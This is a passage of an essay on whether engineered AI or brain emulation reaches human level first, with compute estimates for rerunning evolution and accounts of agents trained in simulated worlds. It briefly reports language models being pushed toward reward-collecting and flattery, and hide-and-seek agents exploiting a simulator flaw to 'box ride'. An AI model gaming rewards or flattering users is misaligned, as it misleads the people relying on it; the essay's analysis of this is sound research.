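1. Engineers can match what a natural system does without copying how it does it.
2. Intelligence is an ability of this kind.
3. Copying the natural system would take longer.

For flight itself, history supports the argument that engineers need not understand nature's design before building their own. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but zoologists were still trying to find out how birds fly in 1996. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, researchers had traditionally used theory derived from fixed-wing aircraft, but its rules did not work for animals, so they had turned to wind tunnels, medical scanners and robotic wings.

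The airplane did borrow from birds, however. The Wrights got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching birds. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series about the history of technology, points out that the first airplanes had high wings and landed tail down, as birds do, and that designers shed these features "one feather at a time". The inventors of neural networks similarly kept the brain's connected units and left out most of its biology. Bostrom calls AI that borrows in this way "neuromorphic AI", and he thought a few more basic principles of the brain might be enough to make it work. So the example of flight supports partial borrowing at least as well as it supports designs that take nothing from the brain.

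In chess, AI engineers matched a human ability without copying the mechanism behind it. Bostrom quotes experts from the late 1950s who thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have penetrated to the core of human intellect. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using a special-purpose algorithm that had little in common with human thought. But Deep Blue could only play chess, which had turned out to be a poor measure of general intelligence, like Go and StarCraft in Ngo's account.

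The comparison with flight is weakest here. The Wrights knew what they were trying to achieve and could measure a model wing's lift in a wind tunnel, but a designer of general intelligence has no such instrument. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* recalls that people cooked with fire for ages without knowing what fire was, and that the Wrights found good wing shapes by experiment. These cases show that engineers can manage without a theory of why something works. But the cooks and the Wrights could both tell whether it worked, so the cases don't show that engineers can manage without that ability.

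The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was meant to fill this gap. Hayes argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that passing it is not a sensible goal for AI. Researchers can instead measure performance task by task and compare it with an average person's, but a machine developed this way may lack whatever the tests leave out. An airliner crosses oceans faster than any bird but cannot land on a branch or find its own food. Karpathy suggested that his ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds. If he is right, AI could become powerful by overtaking people at many tasks long before it reaches human level as defined here, which means matching an average person across the whole range.

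The premise that copying takes longer is also weaker for brains than for birds. Researchers wouldn't have to understand the brain to copy it. Bostrom thought emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. Chalmers made the same point in his reply to critics, and added that the theory could come later, once researchers had an emulation to experiment on. Emulation may well be slow, but ignorance about how the brain works isn't enough reason to expect that.

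### What computers do better than neurons

Another argument is that designs made for computers should reach human level before a copy of a brain does, because they can exploit advantages that computers have and brains lack.

Computer hardware has large advantages over the brain. In AI Impacts' excerpt, Bostrom says a neuron peaks at about 200 operations a second and a modern processor at about 2 billion, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters a second or less, while light travels at 300 million. If a signal has to cross a mind and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can be at most 60 centimeters across, while a system with signals moving at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometers across. Computers can also have far larger memories, and they do not get tired after a few hours' work.

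These figures are easy to overinterpret. A brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at the same time. If each did operate 200 times a second, a single processor imitating them in turn, at one neuron per operation, would need almost three hours to get through one second of brain activity, even without counting the connections between neurons. Real AI systems use many processors at once, but this costs money and uses energy. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites an estimate that the whole human brain uses about 20 watts.

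The bigger problem is that an emulation would run on a computer too. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* groups the benefits under hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. As its title indicates, it covers uploads, another word for emulations, as well as designed AIs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats fast and exact reproduction as a basic feature of software, given enough hardware. Engineers could copy an emulated accountant as exactly as they could copy a language model. We can't use advantages that both routes share to predict which will finish first.

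Pooled memory is one advantage that brain emulations would not share at first. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that each copy would know whatever any other had learned in the past hour. This requires a standard format for memories, which he thought the first emulations would lack. But the minds must be finished before they can pool their memories, so this advantage would come too late to affect which route reaches human level first.

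During training, engineers can pool the experience of 1,000 copies of an agent, each in its own copy of a simulated forest. Each copy tries different things, the training algorithm combines the lessons into one set of adjustments, and every copy continues with the improved settings. If the worlds run at normal speed, the agent gains almost six weeks of experience every hour. Pooling is much less useful for emulation, because a scanned adult has already learned to read, cook and argue. Emulation researchers need a good enough scan and accurate models of neurons, and they cannot get these by running more copies of an unfinished emulation.

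This is the part of the hardware argument that holds up, but only if the algorithm can turn extra experience into general skill. In 2010 Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle to AI and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### Training for results

None of the scores used in training, including the discounted return, contains a term for likeness to a brain. People training a network can therefore accept any network that scores well, whereas an emulation has to match one particular brain. Having more acceptable outcomes should make it easier to find one. This is a better argument than the one from the size of the space of minds because it concerns a search that people actually carry out.

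It still assumes that the score measures what the designers want. Karpathy's account of the pressures on language models shows how this can go wrong. Most of the training signal comes from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then encourages a model to guess what task it faces and collect the reward, and developers' tests on users favor answers people like, which can lead to flattery. An animal has to feed itself, avoid predators and get along with its own kind, and it may die if it fails at any of these. Karpathy argued that this pushes animals toward general ability more strongly than training pushes language models, because a model does not die when it fails to count the letters in a word. Training gives developers freedom over the mechanism, but they must also specify all the demands that an animal's surroundings would place on it.

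Pretraining also complicates the argument because it trains a model to resemble people, though only in what it writes. To predict the next sentence of a legal opinion, a model has to continue as a judge would. Its score does not depend on whether it works internally as the judge's brain does, and whether training tends to produce brain-like mechanisms anyway is an empirical question. An agent rewarded only for success in a virtual world would not be trained to imitate human behavior, but it would also have to learn without the help of human text.

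### The record before and after transformers

The main reason to expect emulation first is that the human brain is the only design known to produce human-level intelligence. An engineer who copies it can be sure that a solution exists, which is not certain for a new design. The economist Robin Hanson is among those who expect emulations to arrive first.

In 2010, Chalmers conceded that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Researchers had made optimistic predictions about direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution in turn, and had been disappointed each time. He thought these failures were more instructive because many of the predictions had been reasonable when they were made. He still thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

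Bostrom replied to this kind of pessimism that the best known mechanism may be more complicated than necessary. Astronomers spent over a thousand years refining an Earth-centered model before Copernicus proposed a simpler system. This is a fair warning against treating the brain as the only answer, though it cannot show that a simpler answer exists. Bostrom also noted that experts had erred in both directions, sometimes overrating their favorite methods and sometimes insisting that machines would never do things that they later did. His own 2014 book, for example, suggested that Go programs, at their recent rate of improvement, might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

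He had a more specific reason for doubting that emulation would come first. He expected emulation researchers' discoveries to contribute to neuromorphic AI long before they could produce even a crude human-like mind. Anyone who learns enough about neurons to simulate a brain will probably learn something that improves artificial networks, which don't need a complete scan. On this view, the existence of a working brain helps both routes, and progress toward emulation may bring neuromorphic AI sooner. If neuromorphic AI came first, it would draw more on the brain than a transformer does.

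Because of transformers, it is no longer reasonable to argue, as one could in 2010, that every path to AI that doesn't copy the brain has ended in disappointment. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) reports that large language models have reached human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks, though they work in a significantly different way from brains. In February 2026 Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that coding agents had basically started to work in December 2025 and could now get through long tasks. A design that nobody copied from a brain had acquired a wide range of valuable skills, and no one had yet emulated a human.

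Some of the strongest support for the first premise comes from critics of large language models. *Large language models are not about natural language* argues that human language works in a fundamentally different way from these models, and that they are useless for linguistics. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* more mildly calls them a poor model of human language for now. If these critics are right, engineers have matched much of what people do with language by quite different means. If *You Can't Fight in Here!* is right that the mechanisms partly resemble ours, engineers still found them without copying a brain.

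The success of transformers does not complete the case, because human-level AI requires more than language and code. Language models can discuss plumbing fluently, yet a robot still needs separate training before it can fix a pipe. This makes it hard to hold, in its simple form, a common opinion reported by Bostrom, that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult could also do everything else, or very nearly. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also found in January 2026 that small changes to a task that would not trouble people could disrupt models' performance. Further training may remove such weaknesses, as it has removed many earlier ones, but a system that has them is not yet as capable as an average person across the full range of tasks.

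This success also doesn't show that transformers could have learned the same things in a virtual world. They learned from records that human brains had produced, including explanations, arguments and corrected mistakes. An agent trained without those records may use the same architecture and learning algorithm, but it has to discover for itself what a language model can learn from text.

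## What it would cost to evolve or train intelligence in simulation

An agent that learns everything in a virtual world, without human records, has to repeat much of the natural process that produced people. The third premise is that someone can afford the computing this requires. Nobody has done it, so people usually estimate the amount of computing by working out how much the natural process used and how much of that engineers could avoid.

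### Two versions of the argument from evolution

Blind selection produced human intelligence, so a directed search should be able to produce it faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. The first is that human-level intelligence cannot be extremely hard to find, because a process without foresight found it, so engineers will probably find it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat the process on a computer, by putting a population of programs in a simulated world and repeatedly keeping and varying the ones that do best, until the computer has done as much selecting as nature did.

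We can estimate a cost only for the version of the argument that treats evolution as a recipe to rerun in simulation. The other version argues that because evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be too hard for engineers. That version also needs a reason to think that engineers are good at hard problems, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution doesn't supply one. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution at all.

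Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Perhaps a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life, or perhaps only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. We cannot infer which is true from our own existence, because people in either universe would find that they had evolved (an observation selection effect). If Earth was lucky, a single rerun of its history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and a developer would have to simulate many more.

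### Whether Earth was lucky

The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1 percent of people in the tails world are, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. The tails world has 100 times as many people, so the two effects cancel and she should think heads and tails equally likely.

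The two assumptions give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. With self-sampling alone, our existence is equally expected whether evolving intelligence is easy or hard, so it isn't evidence for either. With self-indication, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many more planets with people like us. Someone who accepts this should still believe that evolution is easy even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable. Self-indication also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided the idea had any finite probability to begin with. Because it can overrule almost any evidence, self-indication is a poor basis for estimating how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence.

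Under the self-sampling assumption, we can learn more from the historical record. Humans had to evolve before we could ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, but octopuses and crows did not have to become intelligent for us to ask it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Since such abilities evolved several times, they were probably not very hard to evolve from that wormlike ancestor.

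This evidence has gaps. Crow brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program doesn't scale up to general AI. All these animals also inherited neurons, which evolved only once and might have evolved by a fluke.

Timing gives another clue. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks, some of which would normally take ten or a hundred hours. We hear only about those who open all five in time. They must have opened every lock quickly, so their times for the hard locks are similar, and the time left over is about as long as one hard lock took.

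Earth can support life for roughly 5.5 billion years, of which a little over a billion remain. If evolution needed n very improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a given time grows as that time to the power n. Among planets where evolution completes all the steps, the share that finish in the first 80 percent of the habitable period is therefore 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 percent for seven steps, but about one in 70,000 for 50. Our early arrival suggests that there were only a few such steps, and the same model implies at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

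The model limits the number of lucky steps, but a single step could still have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If that step was the origin of life, AI developers can ignore it because they don't have to evolve cells, but if it involved neurons, they may face the same odds. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution, but not severely, which seems right for the stages after the first nervous systems.

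### The price of a rerun

Suppose, then, that one rerun would be enough. Estimates count the arithmetic operations, single additions or multiplications, that a computer would need to imitate every nervous system involved. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation has four steps:

1. **Neurons:** 10¹⁹ insects with as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵ each, make 10²⁴. Other animals might raise this to 10²⁵.
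2. **Operations per neuron:** a simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. More abstract models go down to about 1, and the most detailed go up to about 10¹⁰.
3. **Duration:** a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.
4. **Speed:** to finish in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did.

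Shulman and Bostrom gave the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one should be 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹, or 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. They estimated that ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach about 10³¹ after a century, a thousandth of the corrected lower figure. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs, which also makes it hard to estimate how much computing power an emulated brain would require.

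A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole rerun would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at almost the same low figure. She assumed that the average creature in our evolutionary history was about as simple as a nematode, performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. Including large brains would barely change the total, because by her estimate all the people alive today perform slightly fewer operations each second than the nematodes do.

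In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used energy as a check, calculating how much computing the sunlight that reached Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, a little below Cotra's figure. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but all three estimates assume that nervous system activity can be converted into computer operations at a known rate.

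### One lifetime instead of a billion years

Cotra also considered the possibility that training an AI might take far less computing, about as much as a child's brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. She then raised the figure to a median of 10²⁷, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, for example, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She raised the median again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already buy the smallest amounts of computing she considered and had not produced such an AI.

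Her target was a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed it would be built with the methods of 2020. The difference between such a model and human-level AI is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

| What the figure covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Rerunning evolution (Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
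| Rerunning evolution (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Upper limits from sunlight (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| One lifetime, adjusted for AI's inefficiency (Cotra) | 10²⁸ |
| Largest known training run, Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |

Cotra's evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times her lifetime figure, and still 10¹³ times as large after her adjustments. The main reason for the gap is that the lifetime figure leaves out what it took to evolve a newborn's brain, which is already good at learning.

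The figure for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI. The true record may be higher, because developers often keep these numbers secret. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models.

Training Grok 4 took 500 times the computing of a human lifetime, which is a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure and about 14 orders of magnitude less than her figure for evolution. Grok 4 isn't a human-level AI, so matching the brain's raw arithmetic is not enough with present methods. Existing hardware could reach the adjusted lifetime figure, though. The largest data center on Epoch AI's list has the power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running perfectly, it could perform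 the 10²⁸ operations of the adjusted lifetime figure in under six months. The 10⁴¹ operations of the evolution figure would take it about 4.5 trillion years, more than 300 times the age of the universe.

The computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in just over 20 years. Limits on electricity supply make this very unlikely. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that planned data centers of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Even the upper figure is more than 11 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹.

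### The energy bill

In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated how much energy artificial evolution would take, instead of how many operations. His formula is E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p the population size and e the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. Simulating a robot with a nervous system the size of a nematode's takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a real organism of that kind uses. Scaling up to a human number of neurons and connections, Winfield put e at about 0.1 exajoules (10¹⁷ joules). He then multiplied by a million to cover all the generations, individuals, co-evolving species and failed attempts, which gave a total of 100,000 exajoules, almost 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

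Winfield rightly called the factor of a million very optimistic, since a million creatures would make only a thousand generations of a thousand individuals. But his estimate of the energy per creature, e, looks too high for current hardware. The 700,000-chip data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts, so it could perform the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime using about 1.6 × 10¹² joules, some 60,000 times less than Winfield's estimate. A million lifetimes would take 1.6 exajoules, which is large but conceivable.

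The same hardware would need 1.6 × 10¹¹ exajoules for Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations, over a million times Winfield's total. Winfield's estimate is therefore weak evidence against a short, well-directed evolutionary search. But his conclusion that energy could rule out artificial evolution easily holds for a search as long as natural evolution.

### What could close the gap

Engineers would not need to rerun evolution exactly as it happened. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could skip all this and select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to tell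 which. The rerun would still be hopeless with a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude, but with 25 it would take less computation than companies have already used to train models. They doubted that the reduction would be large enough.

The largest saving in computation probably comes from gradient descent. In natural selection, a creature's whole life yields little more information than the number of its surviving offspring. Gradient descent works out which way to adjust every number in a network, possibly billions of them, with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. This works best in pretraining, where the right answer is already in the data. In a virtual world, the algorithm usually can't calculate how a change to the network would have altered the reward, because the network affects the reward only through the world's rules. It has to estimate the effect from many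 noisy attempts, so the saving is smaller for an agent trained from nothing.

Training takes more computation when results are delayed. Cotra used the term "effective horizon" for the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved a model. The horizon can be about a word when a model is predicting text, but evolution may need a whole generation. For a model somewhat larger than a brain in computing terms, her median was 10³¹ operations if the horizon is seconds or minutes and 10³⁸ if it is around a year. An agent that must learn to plan a year ahead could therefore take millions of times more computation to train than one that only has to finish a sentence. According to Epoch AI's summary, she put 65 percent of her confidence in this family of estimates, 10 percent in the evolution figure and 5 percent in the lifetime one.

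Simpler bodies would also reduce the computation needed. A simulated animal doesn't need to digest food or fight infections, and its designer can give it hands from the start. Shulman and Bostrom thought that testing a creature well might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime. But a designer might remove one of the advantages that Ngo noted may have been essential to our ancestors.

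Starting from human data avoids far more of the search, since the model doesn't have to invent language or arithmetic. Most of the largest training runs now begin this way, but Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* reports that game-playing systems were the first to pass 10²³ operations, in 2017, and that none had appeared at that scale after 2021. The success of language models trained with around 10²⁶ operations is good evidence that the weak reading needs a feasible amount of compute, since the virtual world adds only a stage of training in that case. It is little evidence either way about the strong reading, because a learner without human data might get much less from the same compute.

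### Paying for the world

All the figures so far cover only brains, not the world around them. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that this makes 10⁴¹ unsafe as an upper limit. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, but a developer has to simulate one. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need for a simulation, but they can't be sped up, and Shulman and Bostrom thought repeating the important developments this way might take millions of years.

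Cotra expected the environment to take substantially less compute to run than the agent. That is reasonable for an Atari game, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. If they are wrong, the compute required could be almost anything. Ahuja and Schmidt list estimates of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the Earth down to its molecules and 10⁴⁵ based on the minimum energy that computing requires. They had planned to extend Sempere's criticism but found it hard to make progress.

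The size of the learner matters as much as the detail of the world. The cost of a run is

total = simulated seconds × (L + W)

where L is the number of operations per second for the learner and W the number for its share of the world. For Cotra's nematodes, L is 10⁴. If a very simple world also took 10⁴ per worm, it would only double the total, to 2 × 10⁴¹. But suppose a richer world took ten million times as much, so that W was 10¹¹. The world would then take 99.99999 percent of the budget, and the total would be 10⁴⁸.

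For a learner the size of a human brain, the richer world is cheap. Suppose a company has 10²⁸ operations to spend and its agent uses 10¹⁵ a second:

- With W at 10¹¹, the world takes 0.01 percent of the budget. The company can afford about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, as many as AlphaStar had.
- With W at 10¹⁷, enough for a far more detailed world, the world takes 99 percent. The company can afford 99 lifetimes, about half of what OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 needed.

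So Cotra's expectation is most likely to hold for large learners in simple worlds, and least likely to hold for the evolution figure, where most of the creatures are tiny. Winfield, who has long experience of writing simulators, says that each additional 1 percent of realism takes far more than 1 percent more resources. A world generated frame by frame, like those of Genie 3, needs a large neural network running all the time, which would probably take much more computation than a conventional game engine.

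Developers can reduce W by putting many agents in the same world. If 1,000 agents share a landscape that takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, each agent's share is 10¹⁴, a tenth of what its mind uses. The company could then simulate about 9,000 lifetimes instead of 99. But the agents would all live through the same events, and anything one of them broke would stay broken for the rest.

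## Agents trained from nothing in simulated worlds

Researchers have already trained several agents from nothing, though in worlds far simpler than nature. These agents are the main evidence for the strong reading, in which an agent learns nearly everything from the virtual world. The most informative agents came after AlphaZero, when researchers also tested whether they could do tasks they had not practiced.

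### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with random walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They received the positions and speeds of the things in front of them rather than pictures.

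At each step the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. For the first 40 percent of the game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. No agent got points for using boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders simply ran and the seekers chased them. Then the teams developed new strategies in turn:

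1. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
2. After about 100 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
3. After about 110 million, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
4. After about 380 million, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
5. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

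Each strategy gave the other team a new problem, so the competition created a curriculum that nobody had to write. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy. Agents could ride boxes only because a flaw in the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground, and an agent that held on to the box beneath it took the box with it. Some hiders also ran out of the play area, using boxes as shields. Training reinforced these tricks as readily as shelter building, although box riding wouldn't work in the real world.

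The team then gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and trained them further on each. On three tasks, such as locking boxes in an order they had to discover, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than networks that started untrained. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than those networks, even though they had built shelters throughout most of their hide-and-seek training. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse. It seems that the agents had learned to build shelters as part of hide-and-seek and could not easily separate the two.

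Baker and colleagues also thought that the game probably had no further strategies to offer. Later experiments therefore used many games instead of one.

### Generated games in XLand

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), generates games as well as maps. Its worlds contain terrain tiles, objects in four shapes and three colors, and up to three players. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees first-person images of the world and receives its goal in code. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the goal is satisfied, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed.

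Most randomly generated tasks are either too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore tried each new task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent did clearly better than the random player but still had room to improve. The team trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. To encourage exploration early in training, the team also rewarded agents for achieving a goal and then undoing it. With these methods, an agent could earn some reward on 84 percent of test tasks after 16 billion steps, equal to about 68 years of play. Without the task selection and the exploration reward, the agent learned nothing useful.

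The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It earned some reward in 95 percent of 11,746 held-out tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a person. This was a lenient measure, because a single successful step was enough to count. But the agent also averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on 42 tasks that the team had designed by hand, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek, neither of which it had played in training.

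One test put the agent's target on an upper floor with no ramp, which the training worlds could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might have been looking for a hidden ramp, or might just tend to throw things around when it had no better option. It failed when it had to build several ramps. It also fell into a chasm it was supposed to bridge, perhaps because no training world had a place it couldn't get out of.

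In another task, the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent had to lead it to a particular floor. The agent never managed this at first, but learned to do it with 30 minutes of further training. In those 30 minutes it took 100 million steps, equivalent to about five months of play. A person would probably work out how to do it within a few games.

### Learning a new task in minutes

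DeepMind's next agent, AdA, learned new tasks much faster. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules to XLand that made objects react with each other. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The team often hid some of the rules, so the agent could discover them only by experiment. As before, the agent earned reward while its goal was satisfied.

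AdA's training had two levels, one within each task and one across tasks. The agent attempted a task for 10 to 40 seconds, then the world reset and the agent tried again under the same rules, with its memory intact. After one to six attempts, the program cleared the agent's memory and started a new task. Over many tasks, reinforcement learning trained the network to use early attempts to find out what would help in later ones. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the team fixed the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AdA then held everything it learned about a new task in its memory, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without further training.

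The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. If each step is one observation, that is more than 400 years of play. On 1,000 held-out tasks, AdA improved with repeated attempts in over 80 percent of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players improved at about the same pace over as many as 13 attempts. AdA failed a few tasks that the people could do, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another object, which hardly ever happened in XLand. The people failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because the controls were difficult, and they also complained of lag.

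AdA is better evidence for the strong reading than hide-and-seek, because it acquired a way of learning and not just a set of strategies. But the comparison with people covers only the last few minutes of learning. By then AdA had centuries of experience in XLand, while the people were adapting to it from a lifetime's experience of other things.

DeepMind's later work moved away from this approach. Jack Parker-Holder, a core contributor to AdA, went on to work on Genie 3, which generates worlds, and the company's agent SIMA 2 starts from a model trained on human data.

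### Creating agents and worlds together

In XLand, people wrote the parts and a program combined them. Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposed automating much more in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019). His "AI-generating algorithm" would learn three things researchers usually design themselves: the network's architecture, its method of learning, and its training environments. AdA partly fits this plan, since it learned how to learn while a program chose its tasks.

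Clune thought this path was more likely than hand-built AI to reach general intelligence first, though he was very uncertain. He expected hand-built systems to be more useful for some time. His main reason was the history of computer vision, where researchers spent decades writing programs to detect edges and textures before networks that learned the whole task began to outperform those programs in about 2012. He also appealed to the argument from evolution, which the selection effect weakens.

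Generating environments was the least studied part of the plan. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made a first attempt with a two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course. The walker earned reward for moving forward, lost a little for tilting or using its motors, and lost 100 points if it fell. POET keeps a list of courses, each paired with one agent, and works as follows:

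1. Start with a flat course and an untrained agent.
2. At intervals, copy courses whose agents score at least 200, and randomly change the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps or the roughness of the ground.
3. Discard any new course on which the agent scores below 50 or above 300, since it is too hard or too easy. Give priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
4. Train every agent on its own course. To do this, test 512 slightly altered copies of the agent and shift its settings toward those of the copies that did well.
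5. At intervals, try the other agents on each course. If one of them beats the course's own agent, put a copy of it in that agent's place.
6. If there are more than 20 courses, remove the oldest. Return to step 2.

A run of 25,200 rounds took about ten days on 256 processor cores. With 20 courses and 512 copies of each agent, a run could include up to 258 million training attempts.

Step 5 was essential. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough there. A copy of it moved to a new course with stumps, which it had to stand up to cross. POET then tried the standing agent on the original flat course, where it beat the kneeling one. With more training, its score reached 349, against 309 for the kneeling agent. Wang and colleagues let the kneeling agent train alone for 3,000 rounds, but it never stood up. When they turned off all transfers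 between courses, POET solved none of the hardest type of course.

The team also tried training new agents directly on courses that POET had solved. A score of 230 counted as success, but on three of these courses the best direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost fewer points by standing still than by falling. Even training on a series of steadily harder courses leading straight to the target usually failed when the target was one of the harder courses. These results support Clune's view that an agent's education is difficult to plan in advance. Wang and colleagues did not set aside courses to test the finished agents, but each transfer tested an agent on a course where it had not been training. About half of the rounds of transfer tests found a better agent for the course.

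*Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, aimed to invent challenges without limit. It acknowledged that the original POET still had trouble balancing creativity with optimization. Clune also admitted that POET could produce only what its list of settings allowed. It could widen a gap, but it could never invent a door, a lake or a game of chess.

### Practicing inside a learned model

Agents can also practice inside a world model. In the Dreamer series, the agent tries out actions in the model, which predicts the results and rewards. Reinforcement learning then improves the agent's behavior as if the predicted events had happened. DreamerV3 alternates between this practice and acting in the real environment, so new experience keeps correcting the model.

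DreamerV3's best-known test was to collect a diamond in Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, because they first have to make a series of tools. The agent earned reward for items it obtained along the way. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds from scratch, without human data or a curriculum that adapts to the learner. Every DreamerV3 agent the team trained on Minecraft found one within 100 million steps. Each game had a new landscape but the same rules, so wood and iron always behaved the same way.

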